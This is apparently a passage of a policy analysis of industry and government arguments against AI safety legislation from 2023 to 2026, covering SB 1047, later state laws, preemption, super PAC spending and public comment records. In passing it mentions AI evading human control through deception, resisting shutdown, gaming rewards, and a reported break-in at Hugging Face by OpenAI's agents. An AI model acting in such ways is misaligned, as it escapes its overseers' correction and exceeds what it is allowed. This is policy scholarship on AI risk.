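The paper is about whether models improve suddenly, and it doesn't show that they aren't improving. Its findings are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to forecast a model's abilities. Lofgren and Eshoo could have used it to make a good objection to premise P4, because developers and governments may see dangerous skills coming if those skills grow smoothly. Instead they used it to suggest that reports of impressive abilities had been false.

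Building a bioweapon is an all-or-nothing task, because an attacker who gets nineteen of twenty steps right may still have no weapon. The harsh scoring rule therefore applies, and steady gains in how much a model helps at each step can turn a nearly hopeless attempt into a likely success.

Later models only partly support this. Alexander recalled that GPT-4 could count the trophies that GPT-3 could not, and later systems can do far more. These results don't establish whether the underlying improvement was smooth, but they do show that explaining away a sudden jump was no reason to expect weak models.

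The other study supports the claim better. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2020 workshop paper, Raji and Dobbe compared failures of real AI systems with an influential list of technical safety problems, such as an agent that finds an unintended way to earn its reward. They found that the list described only part of what goes wrong. They argued that safety also depends on the people and institutions around a system, so researchers need a broader framework.

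This is a real disagreement about the scope of AI safety, as Lofgren and Eshoo said. But a dispute over definitions doesn't establish the "lack of evidentiary basis" for a restrictive law that they inferred from it. Raji and Dobbe wrote before ChatGPT existed and didn't estimate the chance of a bioweapon or any other catastrophe. Their paper better supports the view that regulators should look at how organisations use AI as well as at the model.

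### Replies from Wiener and the sponsors

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that existential risks "a-la 'Terminator'" were "not the focus of this legislation", whatever people thought of them. He pointed instead to new pathogens and cyberattacks on power grids and banks. As evidence, he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted an expert who had found that one model's help with biology went from terrible to "quite good" within a year.

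This was a sensible answer to the priority objection, but it slightly understated what the bill covered. The clause on limited oversight and the duty to report a model that acts on its own were meant for dangers closer to *Terminator*. His evidence was also mostly companies' and experts' expectations. It gave Lofgren a reason to take misuse seriously, but it didn't show that a novice could complete an attack.

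Wiener, accused of neglecting present harms, replied that California considers its bills one at a time. He listed nine others, on subjects including deepfakes, election material, automated decisions and watermarks. About 30 of the more than 50 AI bills introduced that session were still under consideration, and he added that some of SB 1047's corporate opponents were fighting those too. This largely answers the complaint about neglect, at least for legislators, who were working on both present and future harms.

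His argument that companies wouldn't leave California was weaker. Earlier predictions of an exodus, for instance over the state's privacy law, had proved false. That is decent evidence about regulation in general, but SB 1047, unlike privacy rules, put liability on building a model. He also said that moving wouldn't help a company that still did business in California. Andreessen Horowitz had complained nine days earlier that the bill's text contained no condition about doing business in the state.

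Wiener pointed out that Congress had passed neither a data privacy law nor net neutrality, a record that counted against OpenAI's case for leaving the matter to Washington. After OpenAI's letter, he observed that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was right. OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safe development and never said that the danger was small.

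The bill's supporters objected to how opponents treated the risk. Wiener complained that some of them "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" worried about science fiction. Chamber of Progress did much the same when the Assembly passed the bill. Its press release, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, quotes its policy director saying that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". If the complaint is that opponents dismissed the danger without argument, it is fair to Chamber of Progress and to the floor alert, which mentioned "speculative" risks only in passing. But OpenAI did not dismiss the danger, and Lofgren and Eshoo gave reasons, though thin ones.

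Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, mostly disputed opponents' factual claims. In *Setting the Record Straight*, it denied House Democrats' claim that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist. It wrote that the bill didn't require developers to follow such guidance, and that federal officials had published detailed guidance in July. The bill's final text supports the first point, because it only required developers to "consider" such guidance. Sunny Gandhi, Encode Justice's vice president of political affairs, told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't expected "such a massive counter-offensive".

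Some supporters did put the danger first. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* of "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI" and called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Opponents would have had trouble dismissing a warning from Bengio and Hinton as science fiction.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

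Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and most of the reasons he gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) are policy objections. He thought it was a mistake to regulate models by cost and computing power, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and the public might get a false sense of security. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He also feared that it would hold back useful innovation.

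The trade associations had made the argument about size in May and again in August. It is an odd reason for a veto, since a governor who thinks small models are dangerous might be expected to want a bill that covers more of them, and most opponents had asked for one that covers fewer models. The argument makes more sense as a claim that size is the wrong measure altogether, but then Newsom needed a better one. He suggested checking whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. That works for software that screens patients or approves loans, but it doesn't suit the misuse route, because a terrorist can ask a general-purpose chatbot about viruses without using it in a hospital or a bank.

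Newsom also objected that SB 1047 wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That demand was reasonable, and a forecast of models' abilities would have helped everyone. In the same message he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He didn't say how much evidence would be enough, so legislators couldn't tell what they would have to prove to justify a better bill.

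Newsom also raised a mild objection about priorities. He praised bills about deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and jobs, and said he had signed more than a dozen on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. He didn't question anyone's motives or say that SB 1047 had drawn attention away from those subjects, a claim that would have been hard to defend given the bills he had signed.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill without disputing that AI posed a risk. To people who thought there was "no problem here to solve", he replied, "I disagree." Chamber of Progress had wanted the bill stopped, but he did not share its view of the risk. He also rejected the idea that California had no role in national security risks from AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. OpenAI, Lofgren and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had all argued that the federal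 government should handle the issue.

Lofgren still welcomed the veto, repeating in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level". Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom had turned to a group of researchers led by Li to propose new guardrails, and that Li's AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. It was fair to ask about Li's financial interest once the governor was relying on her judgement, though that interest doesn't make her arguments about open source wrong.

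## Opposition to later state laws and the fight over federal preemption

The state laws passed after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 require less of developers than that bill would have. California, New York and Illinois now mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. If liability was what troubled SB 1047's opponents, they should have objected less to the later bills.

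### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports on their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, far less than SB 1047 would have allowed for the largest models.

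New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, conduct annual safety reviews and disclose incidents, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul later signed the act, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended version with SB 53 as a law about transparency and documentation.

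Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that the law goes further than the other two because it requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits begin in January 2028.

### From liability to audits

Some opponents in California softened their positions. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in 2024 that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047, but it opposed SB 53 only "unless amended", as did two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 outright. These positions suggest that the terms of a bill matter to its opponents, but they don't show what opponents thought of the danger. The letters and testimony from New York and Illinois are better evidence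 of that.

Nine signatories, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and Neil Chilson, wrote to New York's legislative leaders on 12 May 2025. Their letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still makes mainly policy objections, about liability and compliance costs, with an objection about evidence mixed in. It compares holding developers liable for "unpredictable or theoretical harms" to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident on the road, and contrasts the bill's "speculative benefits" with its real costs.

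The signatories came closest to disputing the danger when they pointed out that the bill exempted EmpireAI, a state project for university research, and asked why any models should be exempt if models are inherently dangerous. This may be an inconsistency in the bill, but legislators could fix it by deleting the exemption, and it isn't evidence that an attack with an AI's help is less likely.

A disclosure law also invites a policy objection that SB 1047's opponents had less use for. Hedger (2025) argued in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* that making companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech and so violates the First Amendment. He also made the familiar policy requests for clearer standards, less liability and a federal approach. In June the AI Alliance (2025) again opposed the bill on behalf of open-source developers, also on policy grounds.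 According to its own summary, it objected to liability for uses that developers "cannot control" and to "outdated metrics" of computing power.

In Illinois, the audit requirement became opponents' main target. Testifying for NetChoice, Bos (2026) told a House committee in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* that no recognised standards, methods or licences existed for auditing frontier safety, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. She also argued that the bill was vague because it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk without explaining what was unreasonable, asking, "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable? 0.01%?"

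How much risk is acceptable depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. A 0.1% chance of extinction is ten thousand times Price's rough ceiling of one in ten million. But the Illinois definition also covers lesser harms, for which a higher limit might be sensible. Bos didn't suggest a limit or say how large she thought the risk was.

Her point about auditors is stronger, though a law can help create the auditing profession it needs. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this reply and adds that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. Legislators had also amended the bill to say who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, but TechNet's representative was still worried.

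### Did "patchwork" replace "hypothetical"?

The record only partly supports the hypothesis that opponents stopped calling the harms hypothetical and began calling state laws a patchwork instead. The patchwork complaint is easier to defend because opponents can make it without taking a position on the risk.

Opponents were already making both complaints in 2024. In its alert against SB 1047, the California Chamber called weapons risks "speculative" and warned of an "increasingly fragmenting AI regulatory framework". Its newsletter, CalChamber (2024), also quoted a statement in which researchers called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". The New York letter of May 2025 paired its remark about theoretical harms with a warning of conflict with other states' rules.

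By 2026 the complaint that the harms were hypothetical had faded. Bos didn't make it, and she didn't call state laws a patchwork either. A week later NetChoice did raise uniformity in its *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026), telling Pritzker that the bill went "materially further" than the laws of California and New York. NetChoice had earlier asked Hochul to veto the New York law that it now used as a point of comparison.

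In these documents, opponents mostly shifted from arguing about liability to arguing about audits, though a handful of prominent texts can't show how common each argument was. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can't explain why Bos didn't call the harms hypothetical, since Bos testified in May 2026, two months before it happened.

### The federal fight

The word "patchwork" matters more in Washington, where the technology industry wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. The main steps appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026):

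- 1 July 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 11 December 2025: an executive order tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- 20 March 2026: the White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting.
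- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes a revised outline that would let stronger state laws survive.

Trahan's revision came about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what the frontier laws cost.

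The complaint that state laws conflict is weaker for frontier AI safety laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' rules "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a de facto national standard, though Levi and colleagues, writing in the same month, call them part of an "emerging patchwork". At a panel in December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited conflicting age verification rules as an example of the problem, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Such conflicts can burden small companies, but they have little to do with whether OpenAI publishes a safety plan.

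The case for uniform rules can support strict rules as well as weak ones. Schruers told the panel that what mattered was having "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said Congress could provide one by matching the strongest state protections. Congress still has to judge how large the risk is to choose between a strict national rule and a lenient one.

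### Officials who dismissed the danger

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed warnings of catastrophe because AI progress had not matched the "doomer" story. He wrote on X that this story depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but that the leading companies' models were performing about equally well.

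This is an objection to the "may come fast" part of premise P1. It counts against scenarios in which one company pulls far ahead of the rest, but the gap between the leaders at one moment is weak evidence about later systems. It also leaves Carlsmith's version mostly intact. A close race might even support P4, since a company that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to stop for safety.

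In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state transparency bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That statement alone gave legislators no way to judge the risk. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

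In September, Trump said AI companies should police themselves because "they love our country", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. That is a reason to trust the companies' intentions, but it doesn't answer P2.

Sacks has since left the post. On Shapira's podcast, the writer Robert Wright, citing an unnamed source, said Sacks's colleagues had found him intrusive and pushed him out. If so, his departure doesn't show that the White House changed its view of catastrophic AI risk.

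### Leading the Future

The industry also sought to influence elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates of both parties who, in the words of Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, "oppose a patchwork of state AI regulations".

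Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, the group's leaders called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" laws that would help China win the race for AI. They warned that such laws could also lead to lost jobs, slower growth, foreign manipulation and damage to national security. In the quoted statement, they took no position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

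The advertisements soon moved away from AI policy. The first, a 42-second spot, attacked the RAISE Act, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), so a supporter's appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, is wrong to suggest that the attacks never mentioned Bores' record on AI safety. The second, six weeks later, was about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator says in a version that Wright describes for CNN. A co-founder of Palantir was among the super PAC's backers.

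City & State (2026) reported that by January, Leading the Future's affiliate had spent nearly $120,000 on the first advertisement and had already put $326,000 into the second. The Palantir attack isn't about AI risk or a law to reduce it, so it fits none of the five kinds of objection, but it does fit the incentive model. Bores had predicted that his opponents would avoid the subject of AI safety because polls showed broad support for rules.

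He lost the primary in June 2026. By then, Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, had together spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That was about two fifths of their total spending on primaries.

Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026, but they never did. Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff in June that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here" (quoted in Stan (2026), *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He had said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending. OpenAI employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt to block regulation, and some later promised more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

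None of Brockman's reported reasons is about the size of the risk. The Hugging Face attack can't have been the cause, because he wrote to staff before it happened, although the news came out only at the end of September.

### Developers that changed position

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed Illinois's SB 315 two years later, according to the NYU Stern Center. Its main objection in 2024, that the federal government should handle such risks, applied equally to the Illinois bill. But OpenAI had never said that the danger was small, so it could change sides without rejecting or accepting any new premise about AI risk. One plausible explanation is that three similar state laws give a large company most of the national rules it wanted. Another is that OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation. Around the time the Illinois bill was going through, it publicly said that "no outside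 political group" spoke for it.

Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 in July 2024 rather than opposing it outright, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, saying that it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that powerful AI would be developed whether or not Washington reached agreement.

Anthropic shared the trade groups' complaint about state laws but reached the opposite conclusion because it expected AI to advance quickly. A trade group that asks a state to wait for Congress must assume that waiting is safe, and that assumption depends on P1 and the misuse route.

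## Hearings and public comments as a record of the arguments

Officials choose the question before anyone responds at a hearing or in a public consultation, whereas a trade group opposing a bill chooses its own arguments. A critic with a good case against P2 can present it to officials only if she gets a chance to speak and the question allows it.

American agencies that consult the public often keep a comment docket, a public file of written submissions on a question. Anyone can submit a comment, whereas a committee chooses who testifies at its hearings. The table compares six records.

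| Record | Official subject | Who took part | What anyone can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Rules for AI | Invited witnesses | Testimony and transcript |
| Senate Homeland Security Committee, November 2023 | The philosophy of AI | Three invited professors | Testimony |
| Senate forum, December 2023 | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | Invited guests | Written statements, but not the discussion |
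| House of Lords inquiry, 2023–24 | Language models over the next three years | Witnesses and people who answered a call for evidence | Evidence and report |
| Request on open models, 2024 | Risks and benefits of publishing model weights | Anyone | Comments, generally unchanged |
| Request for the AI Action Plan, 2025 | Priorities for American "AI dominance" | Anyone | Responses, minus confidential or copyrighted material |

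An American agency that makes a binding rule has to respond to the significant points raised in its docket. Neither of the two requests in the table proposed a rule, so officials were free to leave any comment unanswered. Senators don't have to answer their witnesses either. The British government by convention replies to a Lords committee's report, but not to each person who gave evidence.

### The request on open model weights

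In October 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to report on AI models whose weights anyone can download; weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. The following February, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which contained about forty questions and gave the public five weeks to reply.

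NTIA asked several questions relevant to arguments about misuse, including how attackers might use open weights to threaten infrastructure or public health, and how that danger compared with the danger from closed models and other software. It also asked which risks were the most severe and which were the most likely. Commenters who thought that AI gives a would-be poisoner no more help than a search engine could make that argument in their answers.

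NTIA's request gave commenters less opportunity to make the catastrophe argument. Biden's order defined the models in question partly by three examples of dangerous abilities, and the third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A system with that ability could make P4 true. NTIA quoted the definition in its request but left out the examples. It didn't ask about the subject directly, though commenters could still raise it under the last question, which invited other issues.

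NTIA received 332 comments. Three of them, chosen because their organisations also published them separately, can only illustrate how commenters began. *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the Abundance Institute, the think tank where Neil Chilson works, opens with a policy objection, complaining that NTIA wanted help drawing "difficult definitional lines between amorphous concepts". SIIA's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024) opens by calling the request thoughtful and makes no objection there. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), submitted by the Center for a New American Security, discusses how long open models take to match closed ones. Withers thought that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay, giving defenders more time to prepare.

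### How NTIA weighed the arguments

NTIA published its conclusions in July 2024. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), officials considered only marginal risks, an approach that commenters had generally supported. To count as marginal, a risk had to pass three tests:

1. It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater for these models than for other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models.
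3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

To take invented figures, suppose terrorists have a 1% chance each year of a successful attack using closed models and search engines, and a 1.2% chance if they can also use open models. The first two tests leave 0.2 percentage points of added risk. If models already on the internet account for 0.15 of those points, only 0.05 count against the next release.

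Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding whether to let companies publish weights, but it excludes much of the catastrophe argument. A misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous even if its maker kept the weights secret. If a danger is equally large for open and closed models, its marginal risk is zero, however large the danger is. NTIA's conclusion therefore can't settle whether P1 to P5 are true.

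NTIA's chapter on public safety is more relevant to the misuse route. It covers weapons and cyberattacks, the first two examples in Biden's definition, but not the evasion of human control. On weapons, the officials wrote that getting design information may not be the biggest obstacle, because an attacker must also make the pathogen or chemical, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. This disputes a premise of the misuse argument, and NTIA explained the objection more fully than Lofgren and Eshoo did the following month in their letter against SB 1047.

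The officials were less consistent about how much help the models give. They wrote that no current model offered any uplift over information already on the internet, but on the same page they said it was unclear how the weapons information from open models compared with what search engines provide. The second statement is safer, since a lack of good studies wouldn't justify the first.

NTIA then set out the pros and cons of three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone (perhaps with subsidies). Restrictions might make biological weapons harder to build, but they might also hinder safety research and push talent abroad. Monitoring would cost money and could burden small companies. Leaving the models alone would burden developers least, but officials would learn less about the dangers.

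In its 2024 report on open-weight models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the models' risks. It concluded that the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. By contrast, the evidence objections in the letters against SB 1047 treated missing proof as a reason to reject the bill.

The officials admitted that the main weakness of waiting is that proof of danger might arrive only after a company has released the model, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. They proposed watching closed models for early signs of danger. They called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway", which is why Withers's point about a longer delay matters.

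NTIA warned that models with much better multi-step reasoning might pose new weapons risks. Six weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model trained to reason through problems, and rated it a medium risk for weapons. The rating was the kind of early sign NTIA wanted officials to watch for, though it didn't show that an open model would help anyone build a weapon.

### The request for an AI Action Plan

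President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and commissioned an AI Action Plan three days later. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked for the "highest priority policy actions". It said the plan would enhance American "AI dominance" and make sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation". It listed risks as one of twenty suggested topics and allowed submissions of up to fifteen pages.

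People who feared a catastrophe could answer officials by asking for tests or a better-funded safety institute. Officials hadn't claimed that a catastrophe was possible, so those who thought it impossible didn't need to argue the point and could just call a rule burdensome.

The officials received 10,068 responses, about thirty times as many as NTIA had, which White House (2025) described as a sign of Americans' deep interest in the subject. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to sort them. About 93% came from individuals, most of whom wrote very briefly, and about 95% of the individuals' submissions concerned copyright. Another 721 submissions came from organisations. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from all the responses, 605 of them about collecting evidence of AI's risks, for example by testing models or reporting incidents.

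Those 605 recommendations don't show how many writers believed in the danger, because sceptics who say that nobody has proved a risk can sensibly ask for more tests, as can people who expect alarming results. IFP also found that frontier developers tended to avoid the subject of evidence, although the heads of three of them had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), gives a closer view of the companies. The researchers read 45 submissions in depth and quoted many of them. The table classifies nine of the 45, chosen because the paper quotes them arguing against some rule. It covers only the quoted passages, so the full submissions may contain other kinds of objection.

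| Submission | What it opposed | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "patchwork of regulations" | Policy |
| Google | Fragmented rules for frontier models | Policy |
| Meta | Export controls on open model weights | Policy |
| IBM | Tight rules on open models, which it said could make AI safer | Policy; borderline objection to P4 |
| True Ventures | Compulsory impact assessments, a "gut punch to startups" | Policy |
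| Andreessen Horowitz | "Onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear" | Policy and evidence |
| General Catalyst Institute | Separate state laws | Policy |
| Business Software Alliance | Duplicative compliance rules | Policy |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | "Excessively burdensome requirements" | Policy |

All nine passages contain a policy objection, as the incentive model predicts when officials have already said they want fewer burdens. Only IBM's comes close to disputing a premise of the AI risk argument. IBM argued that open weights would lead to technical breakthroughs in safety and let more people find and fix flaws. If so, oversight is less likely to fail, but repairs don't reach copies that attackers already have, which is also a problem for the AI Alliance's similar argument.

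The question also shaped what companies worried about AI risk wrote. Anthropic asked for compulsory tests if there was evidence that AI threatened national security, and it warned that the theft of a single frontier model could ruin American export controls. Neither point depends on AI having goals of its own. Officials preoccupied with foreign rivals were more likely to listen to an argument about theft than to one about instrumental convergence.

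None of the quoted passages contains a priority objection about extinction, although civil rights groups said a lot about present harms. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for instance, cited wrongful arrests and denied loans. Critics had raised such harms in 2023 to complain about the attention extinction was getting, but extinction received no attention in this request.

The final plan appeared in July 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 submissions from organisations. The White House adopted popular ideas about training workers and building data centres, and promised research into how AI systems work so that people could control them better. It left out the guardrails for high-risk uses that many organisations had requested, and gave no guidance on copyright, the subject of nearly all the individuals' comments. Officials did not have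 to explain why they rejected the point about copyright that thousands of people had made.

### Three Senate meetings

At a hearing, unlike in a docket of written comments, someone can point out that a witness has avoided a question. This happened when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May 2023 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman then said that the industry could do the world significant harm.

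That answer was still vague and contained no testable premise. Two weeks later Altman signed the extinction statement. By the time the same subcommittee met again on 25 July, the subject was easier to raise. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised senators and witnesses for their substantive discussion of existential risk, but the Center is an advocacy group that favoured action against that risk, and it chose which remarks to quote.

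For the November hearing, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) lists three witnesses: the economist Daron Acemoglu, the law professor Margaret Hu and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement*, Peters (2023) framed the subject differently from Bostrom or Carlsmith, speaking of risks to democracy, civil liberties and "even our human agency". Acemoglu (2023) warned about inequality, social cohesion and national security. According to William & Mary (2023), Hu's main point was that either the law would govern AI or AI would govern the law.

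This is a poor test of the catastrophe argument, though it may be excellent advice about AI. The senators asked what history could teach them about regulating a powerful technology, and a critic could answer that fully without deciding whether a machine would resist being switched off.

The forum of 6 December 2023, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", covered the question much more directly. Schumer, the organiser, set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). This time the guests included people who thought the danger was real and people who didn't.

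The five-page *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argued that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) began with evidence for P1, saying that the most advanced model four years earlier couldn't reliably count to ten. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also supported P1. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) expected AI to have effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade.

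The sceptics answered in different ways:

- Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, disputed the conclusion itself and called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Ng is a computer scientist and investor in AI companies.
- Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, objected to talk of "God-like AI". She argued that people have often greeted a new technology by claiming that humanity can no longer control it. Mitchell had made much the same point in Toronto.
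- Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, made a priority objection. Data & Society (2023) reports her telling senators that the best way to address AI's theoretical future risks was to address the ways it was already harming Americans.

Haven's argument would be premise-level if the same measures dealt with both dangers. Independent audits, for example, might reveal misalignment as well as bias. But she also wanted a law that lets people opt out of automated decisions, which would do little to stop a machine that had escaped human control.

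Participants in the forum put the premises in writing, but senators held it behind closed doors, as Axios (2023) reported. Outsiders can't tell whether Ng had an answer to Bourgon, or whether Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, also on the guest list, said anything that his firm later left out of its letter against SB 1047. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, Schumer told reporters that the guests had taken a calm approach, but that doesn't show who had the better arguments.

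### The House of Lords inquiry

Unlike the senators, the British peers on the Communications and Digital Committee reached a verdict of their own. They collected evidence from July to September 2023, partly through a public call, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. They published their report in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. Silicon UK reported that the committee thought some "apocalyptic" warnings were exaggerated. The committee also told the government that its view of AI safety had become too narrow and that it should pay more attention to opportunities and near-term risks, according to SCL's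 *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

This judgment bears mostly on P1, especially the claim that powerful AI may come fast. Carlsmith's own estimate ran to 2070, so he could have agreed with the peers about the next decade. The committee had chosen to study language models over the next three years, which is a reasonable period for advising ministers but a short one for assessing a danger that others expected later.

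Even if the peers were right, ministers might not be able to wait. Suppose a safe design for advanced AI takes fifteen years to develop and dangerous systems arrive in twelve. A government correctly told to expect none for ten years would start too late if it waited that long. The peers' advice about near-term priorities therefore holds only if preparation is quick or others are already doing enough.

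The committee also warned of "real and growing" regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. This warning resembles a motive objection, but it is useful to a government deciding whom to consult, whether or not P1 to P5 are true. The House debated the report on 21 November 2024, on a motion to "take note" of it, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). Such a motion lets peers press the government in public without committing it to anything.

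### Counting the arguments

The Action Plan docket is large, but its commenters selected themselves, so it isn't the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that Carvão and colleagues call it. Suppose that one artist in a thousand sends a comment and one other adult in a hundred thousand does. In a country with 2 million artists and 250 million other adults, officials would receive 2,000 comments from artists and 2,500 from everyone else. Artists would be under 1% of the adults but 44% of the commenters, and more comments in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

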